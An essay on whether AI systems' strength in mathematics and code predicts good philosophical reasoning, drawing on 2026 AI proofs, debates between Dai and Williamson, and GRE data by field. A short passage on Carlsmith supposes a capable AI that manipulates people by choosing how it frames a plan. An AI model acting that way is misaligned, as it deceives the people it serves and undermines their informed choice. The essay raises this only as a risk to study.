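# Whether Strength in Technical Reasoning Predicts Strength in Philosophical Reasoning in AI Systems

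## What the question asks

Large language models are AI systems that learn from text and answer in text. In 2026 they began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Their success raises the question of whether systems this strong in technical work will also reason well about philosophy, where no proof or experiment can confirm an answer.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim about arrangements of points in the plane. On September 8, as Scientific American reported, the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids sometimes "blow up", meaning that the fluid's calculated speed becomes infinite. A month later it released 722 AI-written papers with full or partial solutions to about 372 open problems. Each proof took about three hours of computing, according to allAfrica's *Ai Smashes the Foundations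 of the Global Kingdom of Mathematics*. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers.

Philosophy has nothing comparable. Two days after OpenAI released the 722 papers, Strohmaier (2026) wrote in *AI for Philosophy* that there were no well-documented cases of AI systems solving philosophical problems. He works in both fields and expects AI to drive much of philosophy soon, so he had no motive to play down a success.

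Still, this contrast is a poor measure of ability. Mathematicians keep lists of open problems they agree are important, so a solution to one is widely noticed. Professional philosophy has no such list, as Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out, so even a real advance might get little notice. The two fields have also received different amounts of effort, and Strohmaier remarks that nobody has specialised these systems for original philosophy. The mathematical results are also very new. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, leading models still struggled with arithmetic in the summer of 2023. AI's progress in philosophy could be a few years behind, or philosophy could be a different kind of task altogether, and the headlines are consistent with both possibilities.

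### Technical and philosophical reasoning

Technical reasoning is reasoning in mathematics, programming and the exact sciences, where someone can usually check the answer. For example, the unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points in the plane, that can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n (at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows). OpenAI describes how its model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ = 0.014 works. Mathematicians can check that the construction has that many pairs even if they disagree about whether it is surprising or ugly.

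Computers can do much of the checking even when no human could read the proof. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. The main step that required human judgement was having experts confirm that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

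Philosophical reasoning is finding, building and judging arguments on questions with no accessible answer key and no agreed method for settling them (whether philosophy has methods of its own is disputed). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses "conceptual reasoning" in much the same sense, for reasoning that must rely on argument because evidence is scarce and nobody can practically verify the answer.

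Free will is a standard example of a philosophical problem, and Laas uses it as an illustration in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, an Estonian radio commentary. If every event, including every human decision, follows from earlier causes, then it seems that nobody chooses freely or is responsible for what they do. A philosopher can deny that every event has such causes, deny that responsibility requires that sort of freedom, or accept the conclusion and give up on blame. Experiments can't settle which position is true, but some arguments on the matter are plainly worse than others. For example, an argument that moves from "caused" to "forced" without giving a reason has a gap. We can speak of strength in philosophy because a careful reader can find such gaps without knowing which position is true.

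Many problems contain both kinds of reasoning. Social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, is an example. Take three voters who rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle and yields no ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is general. With at least two voters and three options, no rule for producing a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

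- it gives a consistent ranking whatever the voters' own rankings are;
- it places A above B whenever every voter does;
- its order of A and B depends only on how voters order A and B, and not on where they put C;
- no single voter dictates the result.

Arrow's theorem is a technical result that a proof checker can confirm, but which condition to give up is a philosophical question. People who defend the condition about C hold that a choice between two candidates should not flip because voters changed their minds about a third who was losing anyway. Their critics reply that C's position carries information, because a voter who ranks several options between A and B probably cares more about the choice between them than one who ranks them side by side. A system could prove the theorem correctly and still reason poorly about this disagreement.

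The more a philosophy test draws on technical areas of philosophy, the more a high score on it may reflect technical skill. Strohmaier names decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics among the most promising areas for AI, because answers there are easier to verify. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that the judges of a contest for AI-generated essays lean towards the technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better.

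Machines cannot check everything that mathematicians do. In a preprint of November 24, OpenAI put the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, meaning that the work of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers grows as n^2.25 and no slower. A formalization in Lean covers part of that result. One intermediate step says that any general circuit of logic gates that detects duplicates in a list needs a number of gates that grows faster than the list. If it holds up, this step is itself a major result on a problem open since the early 1970s. OpenAI did not present it as a discovery. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, spotted it while reading the preprint. Lean has not fully checked this step, and independent specialists have yet to confirm it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*,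 describe mathematics as including seeing which results matter, forming new concepts and asking new questions. Lean does not help mathematicians see which results matter. The celebrated results of 2026 are mostly evidence of a narrower ability to settle questions that people had already posed.

### How a language model learns to reason

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, its developers have it predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in enormous amounts of text, and adjust the numbers to make the word that came next more probable. The text includes philosophy as well as mathematics, so the model picks up patterns from both. Developers then usually train it further on sample answers and ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text.

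Much of the recent technical strength comes from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers collect tasks that a program can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, code that must pass certain tests, or a theorem that Lean can check. The model attempts each task many times. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever it wrote on the way to a right answer more probable. Over many rounds, the model practises far more problems than any student does, with a reliable mark each time.

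Nobody can write a program that grades answers to the question of free will. Cooper and colleagues say that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify mathematically or by experiment, because training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If those methods work only on things that can be tested, they won't help with most of philosophy.

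Reinforcement learning of this kind also produced what companies call thinking mode, a setting or model version in which the model reasons at length in writing before it answers. It can abandon an approach that fails and try another. OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without the extended reasoning. Two versions of one Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, from July 2025 allow a closer comparison. The thinking version scored 144.8 and the ordinary one 139.0, and the 90% uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Such pairs are useful because their pretraining is largely the same, but they cannot separate the benefit of writing more from the benefit of the training that taught the model to do so.

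### Three claims in one question

"Predicts" can mean several things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. The ranking claim is that systems stronger in technical reasoning are also stronger in philosophical reasoning. The transfer claim is that training a system on technical tasks makes it better at philosophy. The expertise claim, the strongest of the three, is that a system that reasons like an expert in technical subjects will also reason like an expert in philosophy.

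To test any of them, researchers need scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so different models can be compared on the same tasks. Given two benchmarks and a group of models, a correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so it is 1 whenever both benchmarks put the models in the same order.

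Suppose that human experts score about 90 on each of two benchmarks, and that four models, all invented, score as follows.

| Invented model | Technical score | Philosophy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 20 |
| B | 55 | 26 |
| C | 75 | 32 |
| D | 95 | 38 |

Philosophy scores rise by 6 points for every 20-point rise in technical score. The correlation and rank correlation are both exactly 1, so the ranking claim holds perfectly. The expertise claim can still fail, and it fails badly here, because even a perfect correlation doesn't determine how steep the line is or how high it reaches. Model D beats the experts on the technical test but scores 38 on the philosophy test, and a model on the same line with a perfect technical score would reach only 39.5.

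The two measures can also differ. If D had scored 80 in philosophy, the rank correlation would still be 1, because the order would be unchanged, but the ordinary correlation would drop to 0.88, because the points would no longer lie on a line. The rank correlation can therefore be 1 whether the gain in philosophy at the top of the table is small or very large.

The scores also do not show why D is better than A. Perhaps its developers trained it on more mathematics and the habits of careful proof carried over to philosophy. Psychologists use the term transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another, and far transfer when the two tasks have little in common. But D's developers may also have used a bigger model and more text, which raised both scores, while the mathematics training did nothing for philosophy. The direct way to find out is to train one of two identical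 copies of a model on technical tasks, then give both the same philosophy test. The transfer claim could be true even if the ranking claim is false. Mathematics training might add three points to every model's philosophy score, while differences in the models' other training text put them in a different order on philosophy than on technical tasks.

### Why the answer matters

People are starting to want AI's help with ethical and strategic questions whose answers nobody can check. Cooper and colleagues write that a core hope for managing the risks of AI is that AI systems will help people understand the situation and plan for it, but that many of the tasks involved have no practical test of success. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, gives the example of an AI laboratory that must decide how much authority to grant a research system that helped design its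 own evaluations. Clay is developing a philosophy system and so has an interest in the demand for one, but the example is realistic. The laboratory cannot check the advice it gets on such a question, so it will be tempted to judge its adviser by its mathematics and code, which it can check. If the ranking claim is true and the expertise claim is false, the technical record will help the laboratory choose the better of two advisers, but both may be too weak to rely on.

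## Why philosophy might or might not follow from technical skill

People argued about this question well before AI systems began to settle open problems in mathematics. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and digital currencies, has long been pessimistic. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes how his early interest in science led him to the philosophy of science, then to probability and decision theory, and finally to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. He found almost nobody else studying metaphilosophy, and he worries that people will build AI systems that are superb at science before anyone knows how to make them good at philosophy.

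### Whether anyone knows how philosophy works

Dai's main argument is that people understand the methods of science and mathematics much better than those of philosophy. Science and mathematics each have an imperfect but usable formal account of their method.

Mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics from axiomatic set theory, a short list of assumptions about collections of objects, using fixed rules of logic. A proof is a chain of steps that anyone can check against those rules, by hand or by computer.

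In science, Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of learning from data. It takes every computer program that would have produced the observations so far and combines their predictions of what comes next, giving each program half the weight of one that is a binary digit shorter. No real computer can carry this out in full, but it gives an exact mathematical form to the advice to prefer simple theories that fit the evidence.

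Philosophy has no equivalent, and Dai has challenged people who call philosophy a science to produce one. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would find it suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well on science and philosophy.

This argument overstates the need for a formal theory. Mathematicians proved deep theorems for two thousand years before set theory existed, and no laboratory trains its models by running Solomonoff induction. Formal systems matter to AI training mainly because they let a program such as Lean check each attempted proof. The lack of a theory of philosophy may therefore hold AI back mainly because philosophical arguments can't be checked in this way, and another method of checking them might be enough.

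Dai's second argument is that many people are far better than he is at technical tasks but far worse at philosophy, or at least show little interest in it. He was answering someone who had noticed that he was good at philosophy as well as programming and cryptography, and who guessed that these abilities come from intelligence combined with careful thinking. Dai replied that cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful to survive in their field, but as far as he can tell most of them aren't particularly good philosophers. He suspects that philosophy takes something more, perhaps good philosophical intuitions, but says he has little idea how to break that down.

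These are one man's impressions, and they are compatible with technical and philosophical ability having a strong common source. Suppose that both abilities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.6 across the population. About 30% of people with above-average technical ability would still be below average in philosophy, so Dai would meet plenty of excellent engineers who philosophise badly. He is also looking at fields that admit only technically strong people, and a link between two abilities is hard to see among people who all score high on one of them. Lack of interest may also explain some of what he saw. Most cryptographers have never studied philosophy, whereas every large language model is trained on a great deal of it.

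His examples are stronger evidence against the expertise claim. If people at the top of a technical field are often mediocre philosophers, then top technical skill does not bring top philosophical skill with it, at least in humans.

### Whether philosophy is one more science

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than Dai supposes. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a longer successor to a short LessWrong post contrasting the two views, Williamson holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another, that its methods overlap with theirs, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. From this, the post infers that if AI can automate the sciences, it can automate philosophy too, with many copies of a model working on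 subproblems at once. The author leaned towards Williamson in the short version but six months later thought Dai more likely to be right, though without confidence.

Williamson himself was answering a different question, whether philosophers can learn anything by thinking in an armchair instead of doing experiments. *Armchair Philosophy* (Williamson 2019) starts from mathematics, the most rigorous science, in which theorems are proved without experiments. Philosophers can seldom prove anything, but Williamson points out that mathematicians don't rely on proof alone either, because every proof rests on first principles that they accept without proof. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that they accept these principles because they can see that the consequences are true. For example, we trust an axiom partly because it implies things like 2 + 2 = 4, which we believe independently of the axiom.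 Philosophers can argue in the same way, by proposing a few simple principles and showing how many separate facts they explain.

Many parts of philosophy deal with people, and simple principles about people usually have exceptions. Williamson argues that biologists face the same problem and get around it by building models, which are precise descriptions of a simplified imaginary case. For example, to find out why species tend to have two sexes rather than three, a biologist can write down rules for a three-sex species and calculate what goes wrong. Philosophers do something similar when they use game theory to show how everyone can act rationally and all end up worse off. He thinks models of knowledge and meaning are far better now than in 1950, and that philosophers overlook this progress because they expect it to take the form of universal laws.

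He also makes thought experiments less mysterious. Judging an imagined case means answering a "what if" question, which people do whenever they choose between two options. If we were unreliable at this, we would make too many bad choices. Its use in philosophy is a by-product of that everyday ability.

Daniel Dennett replied in *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?* (2019) that Williamson was "mainly right", but that armchair philosophers need to know a lot about the phenomena they discuss.

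Even if all this is correct, it supports the transfer claim less than the post suggests. Williamson compares philosophy to choosing axioms, whereas Lean checks only what follows from them, so the mathematical successes of 2026 are evidence about a different part of mathematics. His best cases of progress also come from the technical end of philosophy, where Strohmaier too expects AI to do well. And if thought experiments draw on everyday "what if" judgement, a model is more likely to learn this from ordinary text about people than from extra training on theorems. Williamson gives us reason to expect generally capable systems to be good at philosophy, but not to expect mathematics to make them so. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, he also says that philosophy, though very old, is still "a very immature" science, and an immature science may have few reliable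 tests of its work.

### Feedback and incentives

One critic of the short post replied that the classification was irrelevant, since nearly all the claims in the list of Williamson's claims would read just as well with "religion" in place of "philosophy". For the critic, the important question was whether the mechanisms that people expect to automate science and mathematics would also automate philosophy. Those mechanisms depend on concrete feedback. An AI system that decides that 2 + 2 = 5 will soon fail at something, but one that adopts a terrible moral doctrine may continue to build bridges and write code successfully.

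The post's author replied, fairly, that the list gave Williamson's conclusions without his arguments. But those arguments don't supply the missing feedback, and Williamson himself criticizes the feedback that philosophers now use. His *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* says that many analytic philosophers test theories in a way that is fragile to error. They look for a counterexample and discard the theory if they find one, so one mistaken verdict on an imagined case can lead them to reject a true theory. He recommends using models more to remedy this.

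A commenter on Dai's 2023 post drew a more hopeful lesson from the importance of feedback. The commenter wrote that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so anyone who wants to do good philosophy should do hard practical things, such as building a company or a new technology. Dai asked which philosophical questions this had made clearer. The commenter cited better practical decisions and a clearer view of their own values. This is weak evidence, but if it generalises, a model trained on many practical tasks with accurate feedback might also become somewhat better at philosophy.

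Philosophy's lack of good methods is also partly a matter of definition. Logic and physics were once parts of philosophy, and people gave them their own names after finding good methods for them. If an AI system finds a way to settle a philosophical question, people may stop counting the question as philosophy, and AI's record in philosophy will look no better than before.

Even if the two kinds of reasoning require the same abilities, companies have more to gain from building technical skill first. Customers pay for working code and new drugs, but hardly anyone pays for progress on free will. These incentives could change if unanswered philosophical questions delayed technical work. They also depend on what philosophy is. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that philosophers should clear up confusions in language rather than build theories. If he was right, companies are already paying to develop philosophical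 skill, because criticising and clarifying text is one of the main things customers want from a language model.

### Philosophy as a by-product of intelligence

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), argues from human evolution that AI may become able to do philosophy without anyone aiming for it. Holding true philosophical views did not help our ancestors have more children. Evolution gave humans intelligence and a stock of intuitions because these helped them reproduce, and the ability to do philosophy was a by-product. Adelstein thinks humans have used that ability to learn things that are far from obvious. His example is that logical positivism is false, though serious people once believed its claim that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or can be tested by experience. If intelligence produced philosophical knowledge in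 humans without anyone intending it, it might do so in machines too, and developers could also aim for it directly.

Bentham's Bulldog himself gives the main reason for doubt, which is that careful reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more coherent. Someone who starts from the belief that the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter can reason carefully, remove every contradiction from their views on war, trade and charity, and still be thoroughly wrong. The belief that the universe came into existence five minutes ago, complete with false memories, is also consistent. People reject it because of their starting beliefs, since logic alone doesn't rule it out.

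He answers that humans evidently have good enough starting points to know such things, and that the intuitions a system needs to excel at checkable questions may also help it with the others, though he could see it going either way. The argument also depends on humans having found philosophical truths, which a sceptic about philosophy would deny. I think it establishes that philosophical ability can arise as a by-product of another ability, but it is much weaker evidence about which one. Human intelligence developed among people who had to persuade, judge and live with one another, and very little of that resembles practice on theorems.

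Language models get their starting judgements largely from human writing. Bentham's Bulldog relies on this when he considers whether a system that cannot feel pain could see what is bad about it. He expects models to pick up many human intuitions from their training text, and notes that current ones describe pointless, intense pain as bad. But the same text contains human mistakes, so a model that learned to reason well from mathematics could still reason flawlessly from a common prejudice it picked up in pretraining.

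### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed using success on checkable questions as a guide to uncheckable ones. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent systems (far more capable than any human) to reason in different ways, each according to its own "epistemic constitution". One constitution might give a lot of weight to intuitions, another to simplicity, another to judgements about particular cases, and another to general principles. The developers would then test all the systems in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to the one that did best.

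The plan assumes that whatever way of reasoning works best where people can check the answers also works best where they cannot. This could be false. Suppose that the system with a strong preference for simplicity wins the contest because the laws of physics happen to be simple. Asked about ethics, it picks the simple rule "maximise total pleasure" and dismisses the widespread judgement that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give organs to five others. Its record in physics is no evidence about whether simplicity deserves that much weight in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this danger, saying that getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuition.

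Even a perfect contest could not separate two systems that reasoned identically about everything checkable and differed only in how far they trusted moral intuitions. They would get the same scores, so the developers would have no grounds for choosing between them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the best systems and putting more trust in the points they agree on. That would reduce the effect of one system's quirks, but not of an error that all of them learned from the same human text.

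The assumption is easier to accept for some questions than for others. In an online exchange about AI and philosophy, one participant proposed separating weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at questions that have a factual answer which nobody can yet test, such as whether a new kind of AI system would do something its users would regard as terrible. Developers can select for it with practice questions whose answers they know and the model does not. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including those about the nature of morality, which no fact may ever settle. Shulman's own examples mostly call for weak competence. Speaking to 80,000 Hours in 2024, he said AI could extend expert knowledge to fields now treated as matters of subjective judgement, and he listed philosophy alongside forecasting, history and foreign affairs. He thought progress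 on such questions was possible because some people forecast better than others, but moral philosophers can't score their answers the way forecasters can.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan that makes no use of technical skill. Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, developers use the grades to train better systems, and those systems grade the next generation. This works only if each grader can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Most of us can tell that a great philosopher is good without being able to write like one, but recognising quality is not always easier than producing it. Deciding whether a chess move is the best one is as hard as finding the best one, because both require working through the replies, the replies to those, and so on. Judging a philosophical argument may be similarly hard, since its worth depends on whether it survives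 every objection. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-grading works as well as the plan requires.

### Ability and inclination

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes whether a system could do philosophy well from whether it would. By "human-like philosophy" he means the sort that humans would endorse on reflection. A capable system might know exactly how thoughtful humans would extend their idea of honesty to a strange new case, but extend it differently. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to gain the ability by default, eventually, so he considers the inclination to do human-like philosophy the bigger problem.

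His main example is manipulation. A very capable system might foresee that a person will agree to a plan described one way and refuse the same plan described another way. It can't settle this by asking the person what counts as manipulation, because its wording of that question will also shape the answer. It has to extend the human concept of manipulation on its own, in a direction that humans would accept.

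Carlsmith thinks part of the difficulty is that some philosophy may be particular to humans. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments, yet we may still care that it happens in our way. Teaching philosophy to a machine would then be less like teaching it science, where all rational beings might converge, and more like raising it in a culture. Feedback is also scarcer. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, and can practise on short-range questions in the meantime, but people answering ethical questions never get that kind of confirmation.

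He does see some role for technical skill. He lists logic and mathematics among the abilities philosophers draw on, and he thinks much of philosophy may be clear reasoning plus habits, such as preferring simple theories, that have worked well in fields with correct answers.

However, his confidence that the ability will come by default has little bearing on today's systems. It rests on the idea of an AI system that is better than humans at everything, and therefore better at philosophy by definition. A system can beat experts at mathematics without being better than humans at everything.

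### The published probabilities

Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of "maybe 60%" that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He sets no date and does not assume that anyone will build them. He also thinks AI systems will likely at least be closer to the right answers than humans are, but he gives no number for this.

A participant in the exchange about weak and strong competence, persuaded partly by Dai's writings, put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default, without a special effort by developers to make it so, at 30 or 40%. "Competent" here means only that the system would not cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. The estimate assumes that developers have already succeeded in making the system try to do what its users want.

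One person could consistently hold both figures, since the first concerns what is possible with any amount of effort and the second concerns what will happen without special effort. The participant also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters at the time gave a 27% chance that AI philosophical competence would be "solved" five years after the arrival of human-level AI. The participant advised treating that number with considerable skepticism. Nobody in these discussions put a probability on the claim that training in mathematics improves philosophy.

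### What each view predicts

Nearly everyone in this debate could accept that larger and more capable models will do better at philosophy than small ones, so a positive correlation between technical and philosophical scores won't do much to show who is right. Williamson and Dai disagree about how philosophy compares with other subjects. If philosophy is one more science, models' philosophy scores should follow their mathematics scores about as closely as their biology scores do. If Dai is right, philosophy scores should follow mathematics scores less closely than scores in other subjects do. On his view, we should also expect many strong mathematics students to be weak at philosophy. We should expect fewer such students if intelligence and careful thinking account for skill in both subjects.

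If the feedback objection is correct, training on problems that a program can mark will do little to improve philosophical reasoning, and training on arguments that people have rated will do more. Testing Shulman's proposal instead requires comparing systems that reason in different ways. If it is correct, the systems that do best on checkable questions should also be the best judges of philosophical arguments. Comparing versions of one model with and without thinking mode would be a rough test.

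If reasoning yields only coherence, technical training should make a model's answers more consistent and help it find gaps in arguments, but leave its basic judgements roughly as they were after pretraining. Two equally consistent models could then disagree about ethics, and further reasoning would not resolve the disagreement. On Carlsmith's distinction, a model may be capable of philosophy that it does not do unprompted, so results will probably depend on how testers ask. He would also expect more trouble in ethics than in the areas closest to logic.

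Dai's argument and the incentive argument both imply that philosophy will trail behind expert-level mathematics for now. They differ on how much it will help when developers spend serious money on philosophical training. If neglect caused the gap, the spending should close it quickly. If the cause is that nobody knows how to tell good philosophy from bad, it will help much less.

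## Philosophy and mathematics students on the same tests

Test scores offer a rough check on Wei Dai's impression that many technically gifted people are poor philosophers. Hundreds of thousands of people a year take the same reasoning test when applying for graduate study in philosophy, mathematics or another field. Their scores show how strongly mathematical ability correlates with skill in reading and argument, which philosophers depend on, though the test doesn't measure philosophical skill itself.

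### Scores by intended field

The test is the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many graduate schools use to choose students. In the verbal part, test takers draw conclusions from passages and work out the meanings of words. The quantitative part covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry and data analysis, well below the level of university mathematics. In the writing part, test takers support a position with reasons and examples.

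ETS's *Interpreting Your GRE® Scores* explains that each part of the test has its own scale, so raw scores shouldn't be compared across parts. They can be compared by how many standard deviations they are from the average for their part. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and on a bell curve about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

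The averages below come from ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) and cover tests taken between July 2021 and June 2024. The brackets show how many standard deviations each field's average is from the average of all test takers.

| Intended field | Test takers | Verbal (130–170) | Quantitative (130–170) | Writing (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 937 | 160 (+1.1) | 156 (−0.2) | 4.3 (+1.0) |
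| Mathematical sciences | 14,326 | 154 (+0.3) | 165 (+0.8) | 3.6 (+0.2) |
| Physics and astronomy | 4,039 | 155 (+0.5) | 162 (+0.4) | 3.8 (+0.4) |
| Computer and information sciences | 87,626 | 151 (0.0) | 162 (+0.4) | 3.3 (−0.2) |
| All test takers | about 930,000 | 151.2 | 157.6 | 3.4 |

Philosophy applicants have the highest verbal average of the 51 field groups that ETS lists, and they tie with religion and theology applicants for the highest writing average. Mathematics applicants have the highest quantitative average. On average, philosophy applicants score 0.7 standard deviations higher than mathematics applicants in verbal reasoning and 0.8 higher in writing, but 0.9 lower in quantitative reasoning.

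The groups overlap a good deal. About 10% of mathematics applicants and 29% of philosophy applicants score 165 or more on the verbal part. On the quantitative part, 62% of mathematics applicants and about 20% of philosophy applicants do. The quantitative gap is probably larger than these figures suggest, because 23% of mathematics applicants get the maximum score and would have scored higher on a harder test. Physics applicants are above average by nearly the same amount on all three parts, so technical fields don't necessarily attract people who are much stronger on one part than another.

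Much of the verbal gap may be due to language. According to ETS's *A Snapshot of the Individuals Who Took the GRE® General Test*, 66% of test takers in 2023–24 were not US citizens. Many of them were presumably reading English as a second language. Non-citizens made up about 87% of applicants in the physical sciences, a group that includes mathematics and computer science, but about 55% in the humanities and arts.

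Among all test takers, humanities applicants led physical science applicants by 4.1 points on the verbal part. Among US citizens they led by only 0.3 points (157.5 against 157.2), and the writing gap shrank from 0.5 to 0.1. Physical science applicants led on the quantitative part by 5.9 points among all test takers and by 9.2 among US citizens, which is more than a standard deviation. American applicants in technical fields therefore read about as well as those in the humanities and are much better at mathematics.

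ETS does not report philosophy separately in these figures. Philosophy applicants score about four points above humanities applicants in general, so American philosophers probably still have higher verbal scores than American mathematicians, though by less than the table suggests. In mathematics, philosophy applicants' average of 156 is slightly low among all test takers but five points above the average for US citizens.

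### What students bring and what they learn

Applicants to philosophy programmes might read well because philosophy attracts good readers or because studying it improved their reading. Prinzing and Vazquez tried to separate these explanations in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), using surveys of 649,511 undergraduates at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors.

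The students filled in one survey on arriving at college and another on leaving. They reported their scores on the SAT, a college admission test with verbal and mathematics sections. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any scores on the GRE and on the LSAT, the law school admission test, which at the time consisted mostly of logic questions. From 2010 the surveys included two sets of questions about the students' own habits. Habits of Mind covered traits such as curiosity and intellectual rigour, and Pluralistic Orientation in effect measured open-mindedness.

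Selection into the philosophy major was strong. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal SAT had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. The corresponding figures were 34% for Habits of Mind and 13% for Pluralistic Orientation. Mathematics SAT scores did not significantly predict who would choose philosophy.

Prinzing and Vazquez then asked whether philosophy majors did better at the end of college than their starting scores would predict. They adjusted GRE and LSAT scores for SAT scores, and answers on the two questionnaires for the same student's answers on arrival. They also allowed for differences between colleges. If selection explained the whole difference, philosophy majors should have scored about the same as other majors after these adjustments.

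| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors' lead after adjustment (standard deviations) | Rank of philosophy among majors |
|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE quantitative | no significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The first two leads are smaller than their effect sizes suggest. On the GRE's old scale, which went up to 800, the verbal lead was 33 points (573 against 540). If 33 points equal 0.48 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 69 points, which is small for that scale. The same calculation for the LSAT gives a standard deviation of about 6 points on a scale that goes up to 180. The effect sizes therefore probably use the variation left after adjusting for SAT scores, and would be smaller if measured against the full spread of scores.

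Philosophy majors pulled ahead in reading and logic but not in mathematics, as one would expect if studying philosophy mainly improves the skills that philosophers practise. The study cannot show whether practice in mathematics helps with philosophy.

Nor can it rule out selection completely, since nobody assigned students to majors at random. Prinzing and Vazquez point out that the SAT has no section devoted to logical reasoning, so philosophy majors may have been better at logic from the start in a way the adjustment missed. In earlier work they had found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population on a test of reflection. One of its questions says that 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and asks how long 100 machines need for 100 widgets. (The tempting answer is 100 minutes and the right one is 5.)

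Noise in the SAT would have a similar effect. Future philosophy majors tend to be strong readers, and a single test measures that strength imperfectly, so part of their original advantage will remain after the adjustment and look like an effect of the degree. Students who love reading and argument may also improve faster than others in any major, and starting scores are a poor guide to that.

Another worry was that only the best philosophy majors might take the GRE or LSAT. If so, high SAT scores should be a stronger predictor of taking these tests among philosophy majors than among other students. The researchers found no such difference.

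### Tilt in childhood

Differences between mathematical and verbal ability appear long before students choose a degree. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed gifted American children into adulthood. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) tracked 2,409 people for more than 25 years. All were in the top 1% of ability and had taken the SAT by the age of 13.

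They computed each person's level, which is the mathematics score plus the verbal score, and tilt, which is the mathematics score minus the verbal score. For example, a child who scored 650 in mathematics and 450 in verbal has a level of 1100 and a tilt of 200, while a child who scored 550 in each has the same level but a tilt of zero.

People's overall level of ability helped to predict how much they achieved creatively, and their tilt towards mathematical or verbal ability helped to predict the field. Those who tilted towards mathematics at 13 were more likely to have scientific and technical achievements such as patents, while those who tilted towards verbal ability were more likely to have literary ones such as novels.

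The tilt was already there at 13, so university courses can't have produced it, though a child's interests might have. A child who enjoys mathematics does more of it, gets better at it, and may go into engineering as much because of the enjoyment as the ability. Park and colleagues also studied only very able people, among whom differences in overall ability are small and tilt can matter more. Novels are also a poor stand-in for philosophy. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that high ability is all one thing, since two children with the same total score could differ predictably in what they went on to do.

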